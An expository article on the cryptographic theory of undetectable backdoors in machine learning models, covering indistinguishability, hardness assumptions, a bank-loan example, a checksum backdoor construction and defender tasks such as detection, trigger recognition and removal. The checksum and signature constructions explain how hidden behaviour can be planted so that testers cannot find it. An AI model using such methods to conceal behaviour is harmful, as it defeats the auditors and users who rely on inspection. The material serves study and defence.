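# Cryptographic indistinguishability and hardness assumptions for hiding secret behaviour in machine learning models

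## Bounded observers, negligible probabilities and hardness assumptions

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that the holder of a secret, the backdoor key, can switch on by changing the input. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves like an honestly trained one. For years, one group would publish a way of planting backdoors, another would publish a detector, and the next planting method would evade that detector. Since 2022, theorists have used cryptography to construct models whose backdoors no efficient algorithm can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

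In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount and returns a decision. The bank tests it on applications held back from training and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. This is a sound check of accuracy, which Snoogle would find difficult to lie about. But random spot-checks hardly ever include inputs that are rare among real customers, and Snoogle may have arranged for a rare kind of input to force an approval. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, in which a customer changes the last few digits of the requested amount, asking for $20,013.57 instead of $20,000, for example, and the bank's classifier approves the loan. The bank would like to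 know whether any examination of the model could expose this.

A classifier of this kind is often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture fixes the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the simple operation each unit performs. A training algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the errors on the training data, a set of examples with known answers. The random numbers that the algorithm draws are called its random coins. Two honest runs on the same data with different coins usually produce different networks, so honest training corresponds to a probability distribution over networks. Backdoored training corresponds to another distribution. The bank has one network and wants to know which distribution it came from. Cryptographers have studied this kind of question since the 1980s. In one of the constructions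 of Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the coins.

### Efficient algorithms and negligible chances

With unlimited time, the bank could try every possible application and look for odd approvals, so theorems about hidden backdoors must limit the examiner's time. *A Course in Theory of Cryptography* (Garg, 2026) builds the subject on two concessions, that attackers cannot run for an unreasonably long time and that a scheme may fail with some very small probability. For backdoors the usual roles are reversed, and the "attacker" in the definitions is the bank or its auditor, trying to find what Snoogle has hidden.

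Cryptographers measure both concessions against a security parameter, written n, which may be the length of a key, the dimension of the input or the width of a layer, depending on the construction. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice the model's inputs must have more than n coordinates, or at least more than n bits. A polynomial-time party is an algorithm, possibly one that makes random choices, whose running time stays below nᶜ for some fixed power c. For n = 256, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about 17 million, which a laptop can easily handle, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10⁷⁷. The polynomial cutoff is a convention, and a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as efficient even though it is far too slow to be practical. Garg also allows the examiner a separate program for each value of n, with advice worked out beforehand, so that the guarantees cover an examiner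 who has prepared for models of exactly that size.

A probability μ(n) is negligible if it eventually falls below one over every polynomial in n. Formally, for every power c there is some n₀ such that μ(n) < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ n₀. The standard example is 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 10 it is far larger than 1/n¹⁰, but from n = 59 onwards it is smaller, and the same eventually happens for any other power. The function 1/n³ is not negligible, since it never drops below 1/n⁴. The definition draws the line here because an efficient party can make only polynomially many attempts, and if each succeeds with negligible probability, the probability that at least one succeeds is also negligible.

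These definitions concern what happens as n grows without limit, and they put no constraint on any finite range of n. Garg shows this with a deliberately contrived example in which one overwrites a secure function with zeros on all inputs up to any chosen length, and the function still meets the definition. A bank's network has one fixed size, and the asymptotic theorem gives no numerical security bound for it. Anyone who wants one has to work out the actual running times and probabilities at that n.

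### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers put the bank's problem in the form of a game. A referee tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, draws either a clean model or a backdoored one and hands it to the examiner. The examiner runs a test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The distinguishing advantage of the test is the gap

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|.

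A detector that flags 30% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has advantage 0.25, and its verdict in the game is right 62.5% of the time. A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor but has advantage zero. The chance of a correct verdict is one half plus half the advantage, after swapping the detector's outputs if it flags clean models more often than backdoored ones.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has only negligible advantage in telling them apart. This includes tests that nobody has invented yet, so the definition requires more than evading all published detectors. A method for planting secret behaviour that evades those may still be caught by a new one. Undetectability has different versions, depending on whether the examiner sees only the model's answers or also its weights.

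Garg proves that no test, even with unlimited computing power, can have an advantage larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum, over all possible models, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to that model. The best test outputs 1 on exactly those models that backdoored training produces with higher probability than clean training does, and its advantage equals the total variation distance. This test may be infeasible in practice because it requires knowing both probabilities for the model being examined. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable either because the two distributions nearly coincide, in which case no amount of computing helps, or because they are far apart but detecting the difference takes too much computation.

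A tiny advantage is of little use to an examiner. Suppose a test flags exactly half of all clean models and a fraction 1/2 + 2⁻⁶⁴ of backdoored ones, an excess of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The examiner could collect m independent models, all clean or all backdoored, run the test on each and count the flags. The expected counts in the two cases differ by m × 2⁻⁶⁴, but chance alone moves each count by about √m/2, so the difference becomes detectable only when m is around 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 2¹²⁸/m, so 10 × 2¹²⁸ models are enough to reduce it to one in ten. Testing that many at a billion models a second would take about 10²³ years.

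A cleverer way of analysing the flags would not help much. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of samples needed to tell two known distributions apart with error below one in ten is, up to a constant factor, one over their squared Hellinger distance. Unlike total variation, this measure of difference behaves simply as independent samples accumulate. For the two flag rates above, the squared distance is about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the auditor needs on the order of 2¹²⁸ samples. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the rule to cases where an auditor cares more about false alarms than about missed backdoors, or starts from the belief that backdoors are rare. The number of samples also depends on the form of the evidence. If the test never flagged a clean model and flagged a backdoored one with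 probability 2⁻⁶⁴, a single flag would be conclusive, and about 2⁶⁴ models would be enough.

The bank usually has one model, which is far fewer than either figure. It can query that model as often as it likes, but the queries don't count as more samples, because they are steps in the test and the advantage already includes their effect.

More generally, if one clean model and one backdoored model are computationally indistinguishable, then so are polynomially many independent copies of each. Garg proves this by replacing clean models with backdoored ones one at a time. If an efficient test could tell t clean models from t backdoored ones with advantage ε, then at least one of the t swaps would change its acceptance probability by at least ε/t, and the test could be used to tell a single clean model from a single backdoored one. The proof requires that both kinds of model can be generated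 efficiently, as they can by training. It also requires the copies to be independent, so it would not cover a firm that put the same backdoor key into every model it sold.

### Reductions and what they assume

Nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that every polynomial-time test fails, so cryptographers prove something weaker by reduction. They show that if an efficient test could detect the backdoor with more than negligible advantage, it could be used as a subroutine to efficiently solve another problem that many people have long tried and failed to solve. A hardness assumption states that this other problem has no efficient solution. The reduction is a complete mathematical proof that efficient tests fail to detect the backdoor with more than negligible advantage if the hardness assumption is true.

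All the guarantees in this field depend on unproven hardness assumptions, and for now this is unavoidable. Even the weakest assumption in common use, that one-way functions exist, would imply that P ≠ NP, which no one has proved. A reduction shows that a good detector could be used to solve the hard problem, but the converse need not hold. If an assumption proves false, the guarantee no longer holds, and whether anyone could then find the backdoors would depend on how closely detection matches the hard problem.

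Hardness assumptions also differ in which instances they cover. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, which may be rare. It is hard on average if efficient algorithms fail on instances drawn at random. Concealment needs average-case hardness, because Snoogle draws its key at random, and a backdoor that only a few keys could hide would be of little use. Worst-case hardness is the safer assumption, because only an efficient algorithm that solves every instance would refute it.

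Some problems can be proved hard on average by assuming that a related problem is hard in the worst case. One such worst-case assumption concerns lattices. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors. In high dimensions, it seems very hard to tell even roughly how long a given lattice's shortest non-zero vector is. Goldwasser and colleagues base one of their constructions on the assumption that this problem or a close relative is hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. They rely on a 2021 theorem of Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, which shows that an efficient method for the average-case task of detecting a certain periodic pattern in random-looking data could also be used to find approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. Another of their constructions has no such link to worst-case hardness and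 relies directly on the average-case assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a large group of mutually connected points planted in a random graph.

### Three primitives and a lemma

Between concrete problems and finished constructions, cryptographers use a few standard building blocks, which they call primitives.

- A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no polynomial-time party can find any input with that output except with negligible probability. Password storage uses the idea: a computer can check a password against its scrambled form, and a thief who copies the scrambled form should not be able to work back.
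- A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string by a fixed, efficient procedure. The result is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random string of the same length.
- A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret signing key and a matching public key, with which anyone can check a signature on a message. Without the signing key no polynomial-time party can produce a valid new signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of its own choice, and such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

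The two notions of distance can differ greatly for a pseudorandom generator. A generator that turns n random bits into 2n bits can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost never among its outputs, and the total variation distance from true randomness is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. An examiner with unlimited time could therefore try every seed and almost never be wrong, but a polynomial-time examiner does only negligibly better than guessing.

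Plausible steps in arguments about these objects can fail. For example, applying a one-way function twice can give a function that is easy to invert, as a counterexample from Garg shows. Let g be a one-way function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings, and define f on pairs of n-bit strings by f(x₁, x₂) = n zeros followed by g(x₁). This f is one-way because anyone who could invert it could also invert g. Given a target y, they would put n zeros in front of y, run the inverter for f on the result and keep the first half of its output. But applying f twice gives a function that is trivial to invert. The first application puts zeros in the first half, and the second depends only on that half, so every input gives the same output.

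Indistinguishability is more robust. If two distributions are computationally indistinguishable, they remain so after the same polynomial-time procedure P is applied to samples from each. Garg calls this the Sunglass Lemma, because two objects that look alike to the naked eye should still look alike through sunglasses. To prove it, suppose an efficient test A could tell the processed samples apart. Then running P followed by A would be an efficient test that tells the original samples apart with the same advantage, which contradicts the assumption that they are indistinguishable.

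This lemma is especially useful for backdoors because it removes the need to analyse what training does to the weights. Let P be the training algorithm, with the bank's data built in. If Snoogle replaces the honest random coins with tampered ones that are computationally indistinguishable from them, then the trained networks are indistinguishable as well. This holds for any polynomial-time training algorithm, including one designed to resist manipulated inputs. P may use the coins but not the backdoor key, a condition that is easy to overlook. If Snoogle used the key again later in training, for instance to tune the backdoor, the lemma would no longer apply and the proof would need another argument.

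### Earlier backdoors in cryptography

Cryptographers had met the same problem in their own systems. In the late 1990s Adam Young and Moti Yung showed that the maker of an encryption device could build it to leak users' keys to the maker alone, and they named the study of such attacks kleptography. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) points out that these attacks can work even when the device's output is indistinguishable from that of a secure reference version. The best-known suspected case is Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted in June 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which are always linked by some secret number. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew this number could predict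 all later outputs from one public output. Nobody could tell from the points whether the person who chose them had kept the number, and NIST left the generator in place, saying it had no evidence that anyone had it. A fix had been available since at least 2004, when a member of the drafting group told a NIST colleague that Q could be generated so that no one would know the number, but that the National Security Agency (NSA), which had supplied the points, had ruled this out. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and it was the default in one from the company RSA Security, reportedly after a $10 million payment from the NSA. RSA denied having knowingly adopted a flawed generator. In April 2014 NIST removed Dual EC from its draft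 guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it confirmed the removal in the final version a year later.

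## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

An auditor who plays the distinguishing game has to know what clean models look like. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define undetectability relative to a particular honest training algorithm, such as the one the bank ordered from Snoogle. Their definition uses three algorithms, each of which runs in time polynomial in the security parameter n:

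- Train is the honest algorithm. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which gives every input the label +1 or −1 (approve or refuse, for the bank).
- Backdoor also draws examples from D, but it returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the backdoor key. It returns an input x′ that lies within a fixed distance γ of x and gets the opposite label, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

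Activate must succeed on every input in a chosen "backdoor set", which may contain all inputs. Without the bound γ, Activate could get a refused application approved by returning the profile of a different, richer customer. The definition does not specify how to measure distance. Snoogle will want a measure by which small changes also look small to a loan officer, such as the number of altered digits. For a model that outputs a score between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target of −1 or +1 and must bring the score within some tolerance β of that target.

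The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. Backdoor may poison the data, tamper with the random coins or set the weights by hand as long as this condition holds, which rules out a noticeable loss of accuracy. One possible test draws a labelled example and outputs 1 if the model misclassifies it. Its advantage is the difference between the average error rates of backdoored and clean models, so that difference must be negligible if the backdoor is undetectable.

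The examiner may know the code of Backdoor but not its random choices. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that shows why worst-case hardness is not enough. Snoogle builds a logical formula into the model, and the backdoor opens for anyone who supplies values that make the formula true. An honest model contains a formula that no values make true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that can tell the two kinds of formula apart in every case. But if Snoogle always uses the same formula, there exists an examiner with a solution already written into its code, and it can detect the backdoor by checking that the solution makes the formula true.

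### What the examiner can see

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, based on what the examiner can see of the finished model. Snoogle fully controls the training in all three.

An examiner with access to statistics only learns averages over the data. Let q be a function of the model's prediction and the correct label, and let Q be the set of such functions whose averages the examiner may learn. The backdoor is undetectable at this level, with tolerance ε, if for every q in Q

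|E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃(X), Y)]| ≤ ε.

For example, if q is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. A regulator who sees only the bank's published error rates sees only averages of this kind.

A black-box examiner can submit inputs of its own choice and see the answers. Writing Aʰ for a test A that can query h, the requirement is that for every polynomial-time A

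|Pr[Aʰ(n) = 1] − Pr[Aʰ̃(n) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) stands for some negligible function. A white-box examiner receives the full description of the model, including the architecture and all the weights, and the requirement becomes

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

A white-box examiner can run the model on any input, so white-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, but the converse is false. Suppose Snoogle's model approves every application for exactly $11,111.11. This hardly changes any average, but an examiner who knows the amount can expose the backdoor with one query. Snoogle could instead use a random n-bit password, hidden in the least significant digits of the application. An examiner who makes t queries then finds the password with probability at most t/2ⁿ, which is negligible for any polynomial t. But the password is written in the model's code, as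 Kalavasis and colleagues point out, so a white-box examiner can read it.

### Whether customers can copy a trigger

The password has another drawback for Snoogle. A customer who buys one cleaned profile could find the password in it and use it to clean their friends' profiles. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggering inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones. This property is separate from undetectability. One of their backdoors is white-box undetectable, but its Activate algorithm adds the same secret vector to every input, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting the original input x from the altered input x′. Their signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, but a white-box examiner may be able to find it.

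It is too strict to require that nobody who has seen some triggering inputs can produce a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels, where "new" means that they had not asked Activate about the first input of the pair. A customer can produce such a pair just by reusing a trigger they bought. Suppose a customer asks for help with a refused application for $20,000 and receives $20,013.57, which the bank approves. The customer can then pair $20,013.56, which the bank refuses, with $20,013.57. The two amounts are close, their labels differ, and the customer never asked about $20,013.56.

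Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that the second input of the pair, the supposed new trigger, must not be one Activate has already returned. The customer could still meet this requirement as written by listing the same two amounts in the opposite order, so the exclusion should cover both inputs.

Another problem is that ordinary classifiers often have adversarial examples, inputs with a small change that flips the label, and anyone may be able to find them without a backdoor. A definition that forbids finding any new pair might then be impossible to satisfy. The definition instead compares two worlds:

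- In the real world, an attacker receives the model h̃ and may ask Activate for polynomially many triggering inputs, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. Let p_real be the probability that the attacker then produces a new pair.
- In the ideal world, an attacker receives only h̃. Let p_ideal be the probability of producing such a pair there.

The backdoor is non-replicable if for every polynomial-time attacker in the real world there is one in the ideal world such that p_real − p_ideal ≤ negl(n). Whatever customers can do with the triggers they have bought, someone could do almost as well without them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if Train only produces classifiers without adversarial examples, the guarantee becomes absolute, and nobody can find a new trigger without the key.

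Neither property requires the key to give its holder an advantage over outsiders. If honest classifiers already have easily found adversarial examples at every input, Backdoor could run Train, and Activate could search for an adversarial example. This would meet the definition of an undetectable backdoor without any secret. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that the 2022 work never compares the key-holder with an outsider. They report that in one of its white-box constructions an outsider can efficiently do better than the key-holder, so the key gives no exclusive power, although the proof of undetectability still holds.

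Their own definition rules this out. It concerns pairs of different inputs that the model maps to unusually close outputs. For any input, the key-holder must be able to find a different input whose output is within δ₀ of the original's, while no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can find even one pair with outputs within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The ratio δ₁/δ₀ is the backdoor's strength, and they consider a backdoor meaningful only if this is above 1.

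### Five tasks for a defender

Undetectability concerns only the question of whether a given model has a backdoor. A bank may want other things as well.

| Task | What the defender has | What the defender must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor | A model | A verdict on the model |
| Eliciting a trigger | A model | One triggering input |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | A model and examples of triggering and ordinary inputs | A rule that predicts which other inputs are triggers |
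| Recognising a trigger | A model and one incoming input | A verdict on that input |
| Removing the behaviour | A model | A model, or individual answers, free of the backdoor |

Detecting a backdoor, recognising its triggers, removing it and producing a trigger are separate tasks, and a defender who fails at one may still succeed at the others. Suppose the code of a loan model contains a one-way function f and a value c, and the model approves any application whose last n bits b satisfy f(b) = c. A white-box examiner can see the backdoor and its trigger rule in the code. The bank can recognise triggers by checking whether f(b) = c for each incoming application, and it can remove the backdoor by deleting one line. But the examiner can't produce a trigger, because that would require inverting f.

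A defender may also find triggers without learning the rule that selects them. Suppose a backdoored model approves about one in a thousand hopeless applications, all of which a model without the backdoor would refuse. It selects them with a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from random ones. An auditor who can only query the model will find a wrongly approved application after about a thousand attempts. That application is a trigger, and finding it exposes the backdoor. But collecting more triggers won't help the auditor predict, without running the model, which other applications it will approve.

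Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that blocking individual triggers is futile against an attacker who can always generate another. Kaneko's results concern only reconstruction, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from detecting a backdoor, eliciting one trigger and removing the behaviour.

Recognising a backdoor's trigger can be easy even where detecting the backdoor itself is impossible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies recognition as a game. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an original function, and a referee then draws a trigger at random from the distribution. The attacker must produce a backdoored function that disagrees with the original on the trigger, but on at most a small fraction of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original function with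 a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

In one example, each function returns 1 on exactly one n-bit input and 0 on all others. The attacker picks one of these functions at random as the original and, once the referee has drawn the trigger, replaces it with the function that returns 1 only on the trigger. A defender who sees only the function cannot tell whether it is backdoored, even with unlimited computing power, because in both cases the input on which it returns 1 is uniformly random. A defender who also sees the input can detect the backdoor by running the function on it, because the backdoored function returns 1 on the trigger, while the original almost certainly returns 0 on a random input.

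The attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, it could pick an original that approves only the trigger and a "backdoored" function that approves only some other random input. The defender would then always see a function that approves one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess. Christiano and colleagues describe this as removing an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one.

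The bank could also remove a backdoor without detecting it. It could throw Snoogle's model away and train its own, but this would defeat the purpose of outsourcing. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for methods that need fewer resources than retraining in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, and compare them to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

One of their illustrations is a program that adds and subtracts modulo some number, say a million, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user draws a random number, say 700,000, and has the program compute 20 + 700,000 = 700,020, then 30 − 700,000 = 300,030 (modulo a million), and then the sum of the two results, which is 50. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least about 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many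 random draws is almost always right. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong. The method relies on the structure of addition, and a loan decision may have no such structure.

### The choice of clean reference

Every undetectability theorem compares backdoored models with a clean reference distribution, and whoever proves the theorem chooses that distribution. In the extreme case, they could define Train as running Backdoor and discarding the key. The two distributions would then be identical, so no examiner could tell them apart, but the theorem would only show that backdoored models look like backdoored models. Less extreme choices can have the same problem. If no honest firm would release a model from the reference distribution, the bank can reject both reference and backdoored models without rejecting any model an honest firm would release.

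The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues do fairly well by this standard, at least for one of their two references, random Fourier features. Rahimi and Recht published this algorithm in 2007 for ordinary machine learning purposes. But it produces networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than those in use today.

Kalavasis and colleagues cover any training algorithm, provided the honest firm also obfuscates the finished network, which means rewriting it so that its workings are very hard to understand. They think white-box undetectability is unlikely for arbitrary training without this step, and they justify the step by arguing that firms want to protect their intellectual property and training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that these honest models are contrived, because they must contain obfuscated circuits, and that the obfuscation is far from practical.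 This is a serious limitation for now, because a bank can refuse obfuscated models. It would matter less if obfuscation became practical and honest vendors adopted it.

With a pretrained model, the difficulty is that the user has a single set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) build a reference distribution by adding Gaussian noise to some of the weights of a benign model. Under a condition on how decisively the original model classifies its inputs, they prove that every noisy copy gives the same label as the original on every input. They conclude that the noisy copies are clean, and that using an artificial reference does not weaken the theorem. They argue that a sound detector has to pass all the noisy copies, so if it can't tell them from backdoored models, it will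 pass the backdoored models too.

The argument works against detectors that must be right about every clean model, but a model repository can tolerate rejecting some clean models. The theorem doesn't show that noisy weights are hard to tell from the weights that training normally produces. If they are easy to tell apart, and honest uploaders have no reason to add noise, the repository could reject every model with noisy weights.

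Choudhary and colleagues also require only that the advantage of every efficient test tends to zero, which is a weaker condition than being negligible. For example, an advantage of 1/√n tends to zero, but an auditor could reach a conclusive result by testing a number of independent models proportional to n. Bogdanov and colleagues allow a similar margin, but their guarantee holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power.

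In work on backdoor removal, the defender chooses the reference. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the cleaned model to be essentially the same as one drawn from a "canonical" distribution, which the defender picks without looking at the suspect model. This distribution could, for instance, be the output of an honest training run. An odd choice of reference doesn't make the backdoor seem better hidden than it is.

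### What this means for certifying robustness

Suppose an ideal training algorithm returns only perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no change smaller than γ ever flips a label. Suppose also that someone has a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to this algorithm, and that its backdoor set contains all inputs. Then the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example at every input, but no efficient examiner can distinguish it from a perfectly robust one.

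Suppose an efficient certifier inspects a model and either declares it robust or declines to. If it certifies 95% of honest models, it must also certify 95% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference, and every certificate it gives a backdoored model is false. A certifier that almost never makes this error must therefore decline to certify almost every honest model too. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the same reasoning would apply to robust training algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

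How much this rules out depends on whether the certifier can read the model's weights or only query it. The signature-based backdoor is black-box undetectable with respect to every training algorithm, so if one-way functions exist, no certifier that only queries the model can be reliable. For certifiers that read the weights, the same conclusion requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for the training algorithm, and some algorithms have none. For example, an algorithm might return linear classifiers that answer "don't know" in a wide band around their decision boundary. Anyone with the weights can compute the width of the band and check that no change smaller than γ turns a rejection into an approval. This check would catch a backdoored model that allowed such a change.

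Perfect robustness is also an idealisation. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results showing that, in d dimensions, a random input is very likely to lie within a distance of order √d of the decision boundary of any non-trivial classifier. Some adversarial examples at that distance are therefore unavoidable, so a realistic guarantee can only cover smaller changes. Their random-features backdoor needs changes of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive constant. Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 input coordinates and ε = 1/4, d^ε is 10 and √d is 100.

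The bank can still get a certificate for its own altered version of the model, which averages the original model's scores over many randomly perturbed copies of each input. The averaged scores change little under small changes to the input, whatever Snoogle did to the original model. This averaging protects only against changes that are small compared with the random perturbations, and larger perturbations make the averaged scores less accurate.

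## Triggers too rare for testing to find

A bank that can only query its model will expose a backdoor if it happens to submit an input that triggers it. Snoogle can make this as unlikely as it wants by tying the backdoor to a condition that ordinary inputs almost never meet. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple condition that needs no cryptography, a checksum on the signs of the input's coordinates. The checksum needs inputs with many coordinates, so suppose the bank's model also reads 12,800 figures from each customer's account history, scaled so that each figure averages zero across customers.

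### The checksum backdoor

Snoogle divides the d coordinates of the input into n groups of nearly equal size, I₁ to Iₙ, and draws a secret string v of n random bits. Each coordinate xⱼ has a sign bit, sgn(xⱼ), which is 1 if xⱼ is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if an odd number of its sign bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. An input passes the checksum if every group has the parity that v prescribes:

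⊕_{j∈Iᵢ} sgn(xⱼ) = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n,

where ⊕ means addition modulo 2. The backdoored network computes the checksum alongside the original network N. If the checksum fails, the output is N(x). If it passes, the output is the sign of one designated coordinate, x_out, so whoever knows v can choose between approval and refusal.

For example, take nine coordinates in three groups, with sign bits 101, 111 and 001. The parities are 0, 1 and 1. If v is 110, the first and third parities don't match it, and flipping one sign in each of those two groups turns the input into a trigger.

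A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the input is fixed before Snoogle draws v, its parities are a fixed string of n bits, and each random bit of v agrees with the corresponding parity with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Every input is therefore a trigger for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible secrets. The proof makes no assumption about what customers look like. If all of them had the same sign bits, they would have the same parities, so either all of them would be triggers or, almost certainly, none would.

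The expected share of customers who trigger the backdoor by accident is therefore also 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, the probability that Snoogle draws a secret for which this share is at least 2⁻⁶⁴ is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, by Markov's inequality. The bank's accuracy tests will give the same results as they would for N.

Anyone who knows v can make any input pass by changing at most n coordinates. In each group with the wrong parity, they flip the sign of one coordinate. The groups don't overlap, so each flip repairs one group without changing the others. To control the output as well, they set the sign of x_out first and then repair the groups using other coordinates, which takes at most n + 1 changes. With n = 128, that is about 1% of the 12,800 coordinates, and usually about half that, because about half the groups already match.

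Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the sign flips leave every coordinate's magnitude unchanged, so no value moves far if the inputs are bounded. Turning 3 into −3 could still be conspicuous, but each group here has 100 coordinates, and Snoogle can flip the one closest to zero.

### How many tests it would take

If the bank submits q inputs, the probability that at least one of them is a trigger is at most q/2ⁿ, as with guessing a random n-bit password. With n = 128 and 2⁴⁰ tests (about 1.1 trillion), this bound is 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

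Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't improve the bank's chance of finding the trigger. Until the first hit, every answer matches N's, so the bank learns only that the parity patterns it has tried are wrong. Its best strategy is to try a new pattern each time, which finds the trigger within q tests with probability exactly q/2ⁿ. A 50% chance of finding it would take 2¹²⁷ tests, or about 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion tests a second.

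This argument requires a limit on the number of queries but not on the bank's computing power. The checksum backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable with respect to every training algorithm, without any hardness assumption. The case against certifiers that only query the model doesn't depend on one-way functions either, as long as n + 1 flipped signs count as a small change. Goldwasser and colleagues need one-way functions for non-replicability, a property the checksum backdoor lacks.

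The quantity q/2ⁿ is easy to confuse with another one that cryptographers also call a collision probability, the chance that some two of q inputs share the same n-bit value. There are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair agrees with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so for small values this chance is about q²/2ⁿ⁺¹. Birthdays show how different the two are. In a group of 23 people, the chance that somebody was born on 1 January is about 6%, while the chance that some two people share a birthday is about 51%. For random 128-bit values the gap is far wider:

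| Number of inputs q | Chance of hitting one fixed value | Chance that some two inputs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (a million) | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ | 2⁻⁸⁹ |
| 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) | 2⁻⁸⁸ | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| 2⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | about 39% |

A bank looking for a checksum trigger has to hit one fixed value, so the middle column applies. Finding two inputs with the same parities doesn't help, because anyone can make such a pair by flipping two signs in the same group, and neither input need match v. If Snoogle installed k different secrets, one for each client, the bank's chance would rise to about kq/2ⁿ. For a million clients and a trillion tests, that is still only 2⁻⁶⁸.

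The right-hand column matters when someone profits from any two inputs that agree. Many signature schemes, for instance, sign a short hash of a message, a fixed-length value computed from it. A customer who found two applications with the same hash could buy a signature on one and use it on the other. With 128-bit hashes this would take only around 2⁶⁴ attempts, so designers use longer ones. (The colliding pairs in the definition of Bogdanov and colleagues are different again, since there the model itself maps two inputs to close outputs.)

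### When missed triggers matter

If one input in 2¹²⁸ is a trigger and nobody knows the secret, the bank can ignore the backdoor, because no trigger will ever arrive. The danger comes from customers who submit triggers on purpose. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, separates the two situations with the following symbols:

- ε is the share of test inputs that are triggers.
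- δ is the share of inputs in deployment that are triggers.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, with losses measured on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of inputs the tester submits.

The tester wants to estimate the average loss in deployment, which is δL higher for a backdoored model than for a safe one that behaves identically on inputs without a trigger. If the tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, they all miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava proves that any estimation method then has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on one of the two models. Suppose that 1% of the bank's applicants have bought a trigger (δ = 0.01), that L = 1 and that ε = 2⁻¹²⁸. For any feasible m, (1 − ε)ᵐ is practically 1, and the error is at least a quarter of a percentage point. If instead one test input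 in a thousand were a trigger, 2,996 random tests would find one with 95% probability.

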